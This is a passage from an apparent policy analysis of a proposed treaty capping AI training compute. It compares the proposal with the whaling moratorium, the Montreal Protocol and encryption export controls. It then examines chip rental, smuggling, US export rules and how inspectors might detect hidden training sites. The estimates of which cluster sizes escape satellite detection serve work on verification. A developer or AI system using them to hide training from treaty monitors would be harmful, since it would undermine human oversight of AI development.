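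Iceland had not objected to the ban in 1982, so it was bound by it. It killed 362 whales under research permits between 1986 and 1989, then left the International Whaling Commission in 1992. In 2001 it tried to rejoin with a reservation exempting it from the moratorium. The commission's *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001) records that members rejected the reservation by 19 votes to 0, while 16 others refused to vote because they thought the vote was illegal. Iceland rejoined with its reservation in 2002 and resumed commercial whaling in 2006. By leaving and returning, it gained the exemption that Norway had kept by objecting in 1982.

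Japan stayed for three decades and relied on another clause, which lets any member issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. Its first Antarctic research hunt took 273 whales in 1987/88, the same season in which its objection lapsed, and by 2005/06 it was taking 866. In 2014, in a case brought by Australia, the International Court of Justice ruled that the programme did not qualify as scientific research. Japan skipped one Antarctic season, then started a redesigned programme that took about 335 whales a year. In September 2018 the IWC voted down a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan announced its withdrawal that December and left in mid-2019.

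The main dispute was whether science still supported a quota of zero. In the early 1990s the commission's scientists produced the Revised Management Procedure, a formula that calculates a cautious catch limit from estimates of a whale population and its history of catches. The commission accepted the formula in 1994 but never wrote it into the rules, according to Whale and Dolphin Conservation (2013), a campaign group. Philip Hammond, who chaired the scientific committee, had resigned in 1993 because the commission ignored the committee's unanimous advice. According to IWMC, an organisation sympathetic to whaling, Japan objected that the ban on commercial use remained "regardless of the existence of scientific basis". In *Whaling Affairs*, the Fisheries Agency of Japan says the country now uses the IWC's formula to set its own catch limits for several species.

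Opponents of whaling wanted inspection rules in place before any hunt resumed, and the Soviet and Japanese records gave them good reason. *Genetic evidence of illegal trade in protected whales*, a 2010 paper that traced illegal whale meat by its DNA, argued that the history of whaling offers little assurance that states will comply without independent monitoring. Many governments had also come to object to killing whales at all, and the whaling states could fairly reply that this was not the reason given in the convention. MIRI's proposed cap would have a similar weakness. Scher and colleagues would keep it until alignment research had a years-long record of success, and a sceptical government could suspect that no record would ever be good enough.

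The ban was very hard to change because lifting it took three-quarters of the votes. In 2006 members voted only 33 to 32 for a resolution calling the moratorium no longer necessary. In 2010 the commission considered a compromise under which the whaling countries would have hunted for ten years under IWC limits and taken fewer whales than before, but members could not agree on it.

The figures below, from the International Whaling Commission's *Total catches*, compare the main whaling nations over time. They combine commercial and research hunts, leave out hunting by indigenous communities, and count each Antarctic season under the year it began.

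| Year | Japan | Soviet Union | Norway | Iceland | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 2,769 | 3,028 | 379 | 116 | 6,292 |
| 1990 | 327 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 332 |
| 2005 | 1,243 | – | 639 | 39 | 1,921 |
| 2018 | 640 | – | 454 | 152 | 1,246 |
| 2022 | 270 | – | 581 | 148 | 999 |

Whale catches fell by about 95 per cent in four years, then partly recovered as governments began using exemptions. Even the 2005 peak was small compared with earlier catches. In 1966, Soviet and Japanese fleets killed about 18,000 sperm whales in the North Pacific alone, according to Ivashchenko and Clapham.

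Contrary to what one would expect, Japan killed fewer whales after it withdrew from the whaling convention. In 2022 it killed less than half as many as in 2018, its last full year as a member. Research permits had been its only legal cover for hunting in the Antarctic, and after leaving it hunted only in its own waters. It has since raised its limits, and WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) reports that it authorised up to 412 kills for 2026. That is still fewer than it killed in 2018.

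The ban was not the only cause of the decline in whaling. Whaling was already shrinking by the 1970s because there were fewer whales to catch, and some fleets had stopped before 1982. Demand also collapsed, so the countries that kept whaling were defending an industry that was losing value. WAMC puts Japan's consumption of whale meat at around 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s and about 5,000 now, and says that Norwegian whalers usually take far fewer than their quota of 1,400. Iceland called off its hunts in 2024 and 2025, partly because too few people were buying (The Straits Times' *Iceland kills first whales since 2023, resuming commercial hunt* (2026)).

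The whaling moratorium has outlasted most of its opponents. A draft resolution to open a path back to commercial whaling failed before reaching a vote at the IWC's meeting in Hobart in the autumn of 2026, and the commission still has 89 members (Alberts, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, 2026). Iceland's government plans to submit a bill for a permanent whaling ban in February 2027, which would leave Norway and Japan as the only countries still whaling commercially (The Straits Times, *Iceland to propose whaling ban next February, leaving Norway and Japan isolated*, 2026).

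### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts substances that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The first version required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

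Once the Montreal Protocol covers a chemical, its parties can tighten the limit by a vote that binds all of them, without each government having to ratify the change. Unlike the whaling convention, the protocol doesn't let a party opt out by objecting. Governments accepted this partly because expert panels regularly advised them on the state of the ozone layer and on which uses of the chemicals already had substitutes.

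Many of those affected by the limits on CFCs thought them unjustified at first. CFC producers spent much of the 1980s arguing that the science was too uncertain to justify controls, and Britain and France resisted deep cuts during the negotiations. DuPont, the largest producer, changed sides in 1988 after a major scientific review linked CFCs to ozone loss. It was also well placed to sell the replacements. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol because rich countries had done most of the damage and the substitutes cost more. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs.

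The Montreal Protocol barred its parties from trading in CFCs with non-parties, so a country that stayed out could not buy CFCs from the parties or sell to them. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

Compliance was incomplete. After 1996, factories in Russia and the developing world were still making CFCs that were illegal to produce in Western countries, where millions of old refrigerators and car air conditioners still needed them. Smugglers brought them in, often labelled as recycled CFCs, which were legal. Common estimates for the mid-1990s put the illegal trade at around 20,000 tonnes a year, or about 2 per cent of what the world had used in 1986. Russia told the other parties in 1995 that it could not meet its deadline. They responded with trade restrictions and money, and foreign donors paid to close the Russian factories by the end of 2000.

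Downs and colleagues would discount much of this record, because most of the early reductions came before states had ratified. That objection is fair for the first stage but weaker for the complete phase-out, which went well beyond what governments would accept in 1987, and for China and India, which joined only when the terms changed.

The most serious known breach of the Montreal Protocol came after the 2010 worldwide ban on CFC production. CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, stays in the air for about fifty years, so scientists can predict how fast its concentration should fall once production stops. In 2018, Stephen Montzka's team at NOAA, the American agency that monitors the oceans and atmosphere, reported that the concentration was falling too slowly and that someone was probably making more. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*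 calls this the first known substantive violation of the treaty.

To find the source, scientists used air samples from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which lie downwind of eastern China. Instruments there measure the gas many times a day, and scientists use a computer model of the atmosphere to trace where the air came from and estimate from the readings how much the region emitted (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*). Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case* reports that about half of the increase came from illegal production in eastern China. Nobody has fully explained the rest, because few other regions have stations close enough.

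Journalists and campaigners traced the gas to foam manufacturers. China's own inspections also found banned chemicals, but only very small amounts compared with what air measurements implied, according to a press release on idw, a German science news service. The authorities then made arrests, seized materials and demolished production plants. Science News reported that eastern China's emissions fell to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, some 10,000 tonnes below the yearly average for 2014 to 2017. The global fall from 2018 to 2019 was about as large as the earlier rise, and the world avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, according to a NOAA (2021) fact sheet.

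The foam makers probably wanted a cheaper ingredient, and there is no sign that China's government objected to the ban, so we can learn little from this episode about how a state behaves when it thinks a limit is too strict. It does show how a treaty can survive a large breach. Outsiders could measure the emissions without anyone's permission, and the government preferred to fix the problem rather than defend it.

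### Which features a compute cap would share

| | Versailles | Whaling moratorium | Montreal Protocol | MIRI's proposed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How states came under it | Imposed on a defeated country | Majority vote, with a right to object | Agreed, with money for poorer states | Agreed by the United States and China, pressed on others |
| Substitutes | None for a banned weapon | Other meat, as demand fell | Replacement chemicals, often from the same firms | Existing models, smaller models and exempted uses |
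| How breaches come to light | Inspectors until 1927, then the press | Observers on ships from 1972, DNA tests of meat | Air samples taken from outside | Inspectors at declared sites, tracking of chips |
| Cost of a breach or of staying out | Threat of force, never used over arms | Some American trade pressure | Loss of trade and funding | Loss of AI chips, sanctions, sabotage or force |

The two leading powers would negotiate the cap, but for everyone else it would be closer to an imposed rule. Scher and colleagues expect to attract most states with access to AI infrastructure, as the ozone fund attracted China and India. But their draft also allows force against states that refuse, and a government that joined for fear of force might resent the cap roughly as Germans resented the Treaty of Versailles. Even the two leading powers could come to resent it if public opinion had pushed them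 to sign.

The comparison with CFCs is weakest on substitutes. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, and DuPont could sell that gas instead. The obvious substitute for a larger training run is a better training method, and the MIRI draft restricts research on such methods too. Developers could still sell their existing models and build smaller ones for permitted uses, but a firm whose business depends on having the most capable model would lose far more than a chemical company did. Whaling is not a reassuring precedent either, because the holdouts were fighting over a product that fewer people wanted each year, whereas demand for more capable AI is growing.

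A secret training run releases nothing that instruments in a neighbouring country could sample, so inspectors would have to look for the chips, the buildings or the electricity use, or rely on informants. Before 1972 the International Whaling Commission relied on whalers' own reports and missed more than 170,000 whales. Even with air sampling, the extra CFC-11 emissions went undiscovered for several years, whereas a training run of 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 H100s takes little more than a day at full speed.

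The cap could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade penalties more easily than its other features. Losing access to advanced chips might hurt most states more than losing access to CFCs did, but it would have much less effect on the United States and China, whose departure would matter most. Penalties can also fail if they stop too early, as American pressure on Japan over whaling showed. Japan gave up its objection to the moratorium and began hunting under research permits in the same season.

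The three cases differ in too many ways for anyone to say which feature decided the outcome. Germany, for example, had its limits imposed on it and faced almost no penalty for breaking them, and either fact might explain why it cheated. In all three cases the harm from violations also built up gradually, which may not be true of AI. Each extra tonne of CFC-11 delayed the ozone layer's recovery slightly, and Norway can kill 500 minke whales a year without undoing what the moratorium achieved. German cheating took years to produce an army, which gave the Allies time to react had they wanted to. If a single training run above the cap could produce a system nobody can control, even compliance as good as the Montreal Protocol's might not be enough.

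## Could developers move their training to countries outside the treaty?

When the Treaty of Versailles banned German submarines, German designers kept working on them from an office in The Hague. An AI developer that thought a compute cap unjustified could likewise look for a country outside the treaty. Offshoring could take three forms. The company could move its headquarters and staff there. It could stay at home and rent chips in that country's data centres, controlling the training run over the internet. Or it could obey the cap while some of its researchers and investors left to build larger models elsewhere.

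The closest current example is US export controls on AI chips. Since October 2022, the United States has barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, which limits the computing power available to Chinese developers. The Chinese government rejects this limit, and Chinese developers have looked abroad for ways around it.

### Renting chips abroad

A developer can use chips remotely. In ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, noted that a company banned from buying chips could still log in to a data centre in Malaysia. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, extended them to chips sold in other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the text did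 not expressly cover Chinese companies that only rented time on somebody else's chips, so they appeared free to do so. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips.

On the same podcast, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, said that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was a top customer of the American cloud companies Oracle and Google. He added that Malaysia had been building about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese companies. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that remote access to foreign data centres would supply about 24 per cent of China's computing capacity by the end of that year and 31 per cent by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of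 the rented capacity was in South-East Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

These figures are uncertain. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the controls, told Hindustan Times that it is hard to work out how much computing power Chinese labs get this way. As a rough sign of the scale, he noted that Singapore accounted for nearly 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI lab has its headquarters there. This is weak evidence because Nvidia has reported sales by the buyer's billing address, and many buyers handle their invoices in Singapore.

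The best-known case concerns Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that released Kimi K3 in July 2026. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used such servers in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*). Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) noted that he published no evidence. Fedasiuk later wrote that Kratsios had said Moonshot trained Kimi K3 itself in Thailand, which is a firmer claim than Kratsios made.

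### Smuggled chips and Megaspeed

Developers can also have banned chips smuggled to them. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 chips each matched an H100 and worked together at full speed, they would reach MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in two hours and the 10^27 caps in 83 days.

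Fewer chips would be enough to exceed a low cap. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal to rent 32 servers with B300 chips, which the United States does not allow companies to sell to China. Moonshot disputes the documents. With the usual eight chips per server, the servers would equal about 870 H100s and could perform 10^24 FLOP in two weeks.

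Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation in connection with both routes. It rents computing power in South-East Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and American investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Singapore has investigated whether the company made false declarations about servers shipped to Malaysia that may have been sent elsewhere. Malaysia is making its own inquiries.

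The United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist only on 24 November 2026, about two years after the investigation began. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. Under a treaty, governments could similarly be tempted to overlook an offshore training run when they wanted something else from the host country.

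### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule meant to close the rental route. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre gives large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes. If a data centre will not say who its customers are, the rule treats this as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before selling to it.

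A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains how the rule deals with the obvious ways around it. BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share work, even if only a network connects them. The rule also covers customers in other countries who train models for Chinese users, and chips that a data centre already owns and later rents to a Chinese company. Centres already serving such customers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence, which gives them until mid-February 2027 if BIS published the rule on 19 November as scheduled.

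The rule separately requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user belongs to an American company. Fedasiuk described the four Asian countries as hubs for smuggling or remote access. He found Brazil's inclusion more puzzling, but pointed to its weaker rules on disclosing who runs a business. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that officials will judge each application partly by how well the country controls exports and cooperates with American enforcement.

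BIS set the licensing threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 scores 15,832, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s. The table compares this number with the number of chips a developer would need to reach each proposed cap in 90 days at full rated speed.

| Cap (FLOP) | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Compared with the US licensing threshold |
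|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 130 | One-sixth of it |
| 10^25 | 1,300 | 1.7 times |
| 10^27 | 130,000 | 170 times |

By staying just under the threshold, a Chinese developer could perform almost 6 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, more than the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. American officials wanted their rule to restrict large-scale access, so allowing this is consistent with its purpose. But a treaty that used the same threshold to enforce a cap of 10^24 FLOP would miss most of the runs it prohibited. Governments enforcing a low cap abroad would have to check the customers of far more data centres, including small ones.

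The rule also does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre, because those chips have never been exported.

Fedasiuk expects the rule's success to depend on enforcement. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant who took part in the 2025 podcast, called BIS's enforcement capacity quite limited and compared finding diverted chips to looking for a needle in a haystack. The rule is meant to make up for this by pressuring host countries. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the Commerce Department could restrict imports or blacklist companies if a government tolerates evasion.

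Malaysia's early response suggests that this pressure works on countries that depend on American chips. Malaysia had a lot to lose from the rule, since data centres and cloud computing made up 35 per cent of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026 (The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026)). Yet within two days the government said that its data centres must comply (CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026)). After the blacklisting, it told operators not to host or serve Megaspeed and the six related entities. It is too early to know how strictly Malaysia will enforce any of this.

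### Moving the company or its people

A Chinese developer gains little by opening a foreign subsidiary, because the American rules depend on who owns a company. Quartz (2026) reported doubts about whether Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that a subsidiary of a company headquartered in China needs a licence wherever it operates (Crowell & Moring (2026)). The November rule adds checks on who owns or controls a data centre's customers, to catch companies that restructure or spin off a unit. To escape these rules, a developer would have to move its headquarters, its owners and the people who control it.

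The United States has also restricted Americans' work and investment abroad. In October 2022 it forbade American citizens and residents to support advanced chip production in China without a licence, and within days American equipment suppliers were withdrawing staff from Chinese factories. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 applies a restriction based on the size of a foreign training run. It forbids Americans to invest in Chinese companies developing AI models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

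These duties work best on people who want to keep living or doing business in the country that imposes them. A researcher who moved permanently to a country outside the treaty would have less to fear, because her new government could refuse to extradite her. American prosecutors have had people arrested abroad, but they needed the host government's help, as when Swiss police arrested football officials in Zurich in 2015.

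### How far the chip controls resemble a treaty

Chinese officials see the controls as a rival's attempt to hold their country back. A foreign ministry spokesman called the November rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Beijing therefore has no reason to stop Chinese companies from renting or smuggling chips. If it had signed a treaty and meant to keep it, Chinese inspectors would also be looking for the rented servers that American officials now have to find alone.

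Because chip export controls target only a few countries, other countries could keep buying chips freely, and large data centres were built near China. If a treaty covered South-East Asia, inspectors would monitor those data centres too. Export controls also restrict nearly everything a Chinese AI company might do with the best chips. A cap would still let the company use them for smaller models and for serving customers, so a developer under a cap would have less reason to move abroad.

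Other differences suggest that offshoring could be worse under a cap. American developers, who have more money than their Chinese rivals, would also be looking for somewhere to train. The Chinese companies that rented chips mostly believed it was legal, though BIS now says that its 2023 rule already prohibited some of these arrangements, so their conduct is better evidence of how quickly developers will use a loophole than of how many would risk prosecution.

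### American encryption in the 1990s

In the 1990s, the United States tried to limit exports of another computing technology, encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra binary digit, or bit, in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign communications, so companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were at most 40 bits long, while the versions they sold at home often used 128-bit keys.

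Computers soon made the limit look far too low. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message protected by a 40-bit key in eight days, using spare time on the machines he had access to. Foreign customers knew that the American export versions were weak and could buy stronger products elsewhere. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption.

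Some American companies arranged to have encryption software written abroad. In 1997 Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell encryption software written by Elvis+, a Russian company in which it held a stake. In 1999 RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary and hired two local programmers whose free encryption software was already widely used. American law forbade Americans to help foreigners build strong encryption, so these companies relied on people already abroad. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages.

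American software companies complained throughout that they were losing sales to foreign competitors. In 1998 the government let them export software with 56-bit keys more freely, and in January 2000 it let them sell software with keys of any length to most private customers abroad after a single review. The limit had stayed at or near 40 bits for about eight years.

The survey counted products rather than relocations, and most of the 805 encryption products came from foreign companies that might have written them anyway. Foreign competition and lobbying at home probably did more to end the limit than the few American firms that moved work abroad. Encryption was also much easier to move than AI training, since it needed only a few good programmers and ordinary computers. Research into more efficient training methods is a closer equivalent in AI, because it needs far fewer chips than training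 a frontier model. MIRI's draft would restrict that research as well.

### Technologies that did not move

Other restricted industries stayed where they were or stagnated everywhere. In the United States, stricter safety regulation and rising costs made new nuclear power stations uneconomic, and no reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. Other countries went on building reactors, but design research did not flourish abroad. Nearly all reactors built today use types developed by 1970. China's recent molten-salt reactor follows an American experiment from the 1960s, and its new pebble-bed reactor follows a German one that started up in 1967.

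Russia and China approved Covid-19 vaccines before Western regulators did, with less testing, but the most effective vaccines still came from companies under the stricter Western rules. States outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have not led in weapons design either. India, Pakistan and North Korea appear to have arsenals comparable to those of the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1940s and 1950s.

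Moving would likely be difficult because leading research depends on a few places with experienced people, suppliers, investors and reliable courts. Such places take decades to develop, and rules that drive research out of one do not create another elsewhere. Countries that ignore international rules also tend to be unattractive to scientists with other options.

The nuclear and medical examples are weaker than they first appear, though, because the people who might have moved had little to gain. Few investors wanted to pay for a new kind of reactor anywhere, whereas investors in AI expect enormous profits. Developers can also train a model abroad and bring it back as a file. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced controls on exporting the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the Trump administration never enforced them and formally withdrew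 them in the November rule. AI research is also easy to do remotely, so researchers can join a foreign project without moving.

### Relocation under a treaty led by the United States and China

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty, argues that a coalition including the United States and China could make relocation very hard, mainly because advanced AI chips come from so few suppliers. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of these chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. The machines that print their finest circuits come only from the Dutch company ASML, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the specialised memory they use. China is trying to reproduce every step, but progress is slow. If all these countries were parties, a developer that moved to a non-party would find no new chips there,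 and existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete.

The treaty would put the parties' own chips in monitored clusters, where inspectors could see training runs by outsiders who rent the chips as well as by the parties. The American approach instead relies on chip sellers to find out whom a foreign data centre serves. Inspectors who watch the chips do not have to trace ownership through several companies.

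Under the draft's duty not to assist, citizens and companies of member countries could not fund, host, supervise, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world. A researcher who moved to a country outside the treaty to continue such work would risk arrest. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in selected organisations to find out about planned moves. The coalition would also pay for former frontier researchers to take up safer work, making them more expensive for countries outside the treaty to hire.

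The draft allows sanctions and force against non-parties. The parties could also ban imports of AI services from non-parties, so a developer that moved would lose its largest markets. The ban would be harder to apply to downloadable models such as Kimi K3, although running a large model still takes many chips.

The same team lists ways non-parties could undermine the treaty. Monitoring them costs money, which discourages small states from joining. Companies in party states could secretly send research to places that nobody monitors. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a handful of emigrants could make a large difference. If a non-party seemed close to superintelligence, parties that doubted they could stop it might abandon the treaty and race. Companies outside the treaty could sell AI more cheaply because they avoided the cost of compliance, and their competitors would then lobby governments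 to leave or never join.

In the encryption dispute, lobbying by companies that were losing business abroad helped to end the limit, which supports the last of these worries. The evidence on emigration is mixed. Nuclear engineering does not seem to have flourished elsewhere after it declined in America, which suggests that a few people may not be enough to carry a research field abroad. But researchers who moved to a country outside the treaty with plenty of chips could continue much as before, without needing a new industry around them.

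Non-parties could also improve chips and training methods until they needed fewer chips for a dangerous model. The team expects that a state with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage this way. If the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite continued in a non-party, it would take a little over four years to make up for having a hundredth of the computing power. Progress would probably be slower there, because most of the researchers and chips behind the trend are in countries the treaty would cover. But the estimate depends on keeping those researchers from moving to non-parties.

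### The likeliest route, and what happens if a major chip holder stays out

Renting chips abroad remotely is the most plausible form of offshoring because it is fast and lets a developer keep its staff. Chinese companies did this on a large scale as soon as it seemed legal. Moving a whole company is the least plausible, since treaty parties can keep applying their rules to its owners and its new host country could not buy chips. Researchers could leave more easily than companies, but they would need somewhere with enough chips to make the move worthwhile.

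All of this depends on how many chips there are outside the treaty. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, that number hardly matters, because a 90-day run at the cap needs only about 130 H100s, which fit in 17 servers, and smugglers could deliver them almost anywhere. With a cap of 10^27, a 90-day run would take about 130,000 H100s, nearly as many as the central estimate for all chips smuggled into China in 2024. A small country outside the treaty would find it very hard to collect that many, and harder still to do so unnoticed. So offshoring to small states is mainly a problem for low caps.

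A non-party that already had a large stock of chips, such as 100,000 H100s, could reach 10^27 FLOP in about four months and rent the chips to foreign developers the rest of the time. Refusing to sell it more would take years to have much effect. The MIRI team therefore thinks it vital that the countries with the most chips join. It thinks most of them depend so heavily on trade with the United States or China that pressure would bring them in. Malaysia's response to the November rule fits this view, but Washington only asked it to turn away certain customers, while a treaty would require it to accept inspectors and a cap on its own training.

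If China stayed out, however, its developers could train at home on the chips they have and the ones Chinese factories make. Foreign developers could rent capacity from Chinese cloud companies, which already run data centres abroad, including Alibaba Cloud's six in Malaysia. American legal duties on citizens and investors would still discourage Americans from taking part. But Washington would have little reason to hold its own developers to a cap while Chinese developers kept training without one.

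If the United States stayed out, the treaty would lose most of its control over chip supply. The other parties might still have the cooperation of Taiwan's chipmakers and the machine supplier ASML, but both have so far followed American export policy. Developers elsewhere who thought the cap too strict could then legally move to the United States, which already has most of the leading AI companies.

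## Could training be hidden inside countries that have joined?

If the states with the most chips joined the treaty, a developer that thought the cap too strict would have few places to move to. It could instead stay and train above the cap in secret. A government could do the same, by running the project itself or by shielding a favoured company. Governments would be harder to catch than companies, because they control the airspace, electricity records and police that others would rely on to find the site.

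Nobody has yet had to search for a hidden training run under an AI treaty. Researchers have instead estimated which data centres outsiders can find, how many chips they can account for, and how many people a secret project would need.

### Three tasks for inspectors

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any set of chips large enough to break a treaty must be under the treaty's control. Inspectors would have to watch the chips they know about, track new ones from the factory to a monitored site, and find existing ones that nobody has declared.

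Inspectors should be able to monitor known chips at any cap. They can install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's reported work to see whether the results match. If they still cannot tell what the chips are doing, they can shut the site down as a last resort. A lower cap makes monitoring more expensive, because more sites need it, but no less reliable.

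Tracking new chips also looks feasible, because few factories make them and governments could halt production if tracking failed. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. Even if simpler chips became good enough, a factory making them would be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

Undeclared chips are harder to find at smaller sites, which leave fewer traces and resemble more of the buildings around them. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for these chips to be the first task to fail as the cap falls. If the tracking of new chips works, the search matters mainly when the treaty begins, because no new chips could reach hidden sites afterwards. The eight proposals they reviewed focus more on policing declared sites than on this search.

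### What outsiders can find

Outsiders can find most large data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that this holds down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips), if nobody is trying to hide the site. A site that size draws about 10 megawatts, and satellite images show cooling equipment that would be unusual on any other building of its size. Smaller data centres use the same sort of cooling as hospitals and hotels.

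The number of places to check rises steeply as the size threshold falls. By one estimate, there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly visit all of the first group, but not all of the second.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

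Ownership records can help investigators detect hidden training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI computing, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They take that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. But investigators also need to know where the chips are, which ownership alone does not show. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

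The 10,000 figure is uncertain because it rests on a single analysis of satellite images. In that analysis, a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Koopmanschap and Barten say this proves that detection works at that scale but does not establish the smallest site a determined search could find. Intelligence agencies may also do better than researchers who rely on public images. The estimate for deliberately hidden sites is even more uncertain.

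The limit also depends more on electricity than on the number of chips. As chips become more efficient, a 10-megawatt site can do more training. If efficiency doubled, the largest run that could escape notice at one site would double too.

### What this means for the level of the cap

Earlier comparisons assumed that chips run at their full rated speed. If training achieves about 40 per cent of that speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, or 3.5 × 10^21 over 100 days. The table uses the 100-day figure to compare four sizes of run with the detection limit. None of the plans compared here includes a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but a run of that size shows where the detection limit falls.

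| Size of run (FLOP) | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Compared with the detection limit | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 3 per cent of it | 3 days |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 29 per cent of it | 29 days |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 2.9 times | 290 days |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 29 times | 8 years |

A site too small for satellites to pick out could finish a training run of at most about 3 × 10^25 in 100 days, so a developer could use one to break a cap of 10^24 or 10^25. A cap of 10^27 is about thirty times larger than that run, so secretly breaking it would take either a much larger site or many years.

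A cap of 10^27 is not completely safe either. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would reach it in about ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a site would be difficult to conceal, but they cannot rule it out. Only a state or a very rich company could attempt that, whereas hundreds of universities and firms could probably assemble 290 chips.

A chip registry would also have to be much more complete to rule out small secret runs than large ones. To rule out a run of 10^24, it could miss no more than 290 of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, or about one in 70,000. For 10^27 it could miss one in 70. In a post about secret projects inside member states, a researcher at MIRI guessed that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but added that "Nobody knows". The low end of that guess would be enough chips for more than thirty runs of 10^24 at once. The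 high end would be enough for one run of 10^27, but a single project would have to collect more than half of them.

MIRI points out that the hidden stock of chips would shrink as they wore out. But if training methods kept improving threefold a year despite the draft's limits on research, each remaining chip would accomplish more.

Larger runs also take longer, which leaves more time for them to be discovered. Suppose a hidden site has a 5 per cent chance of discovery each month. A project that needed 100 days would have a 16 per cent chance of being found before it finished, and one that spent 290 days on a run of 10^26 operations would have a 39 per cent chance. One that needed eight years to reach 10^27 would almost certainly be found. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out the months of preparation before the run starts, which could be riskier than the run itself.

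### Training spread over several sites

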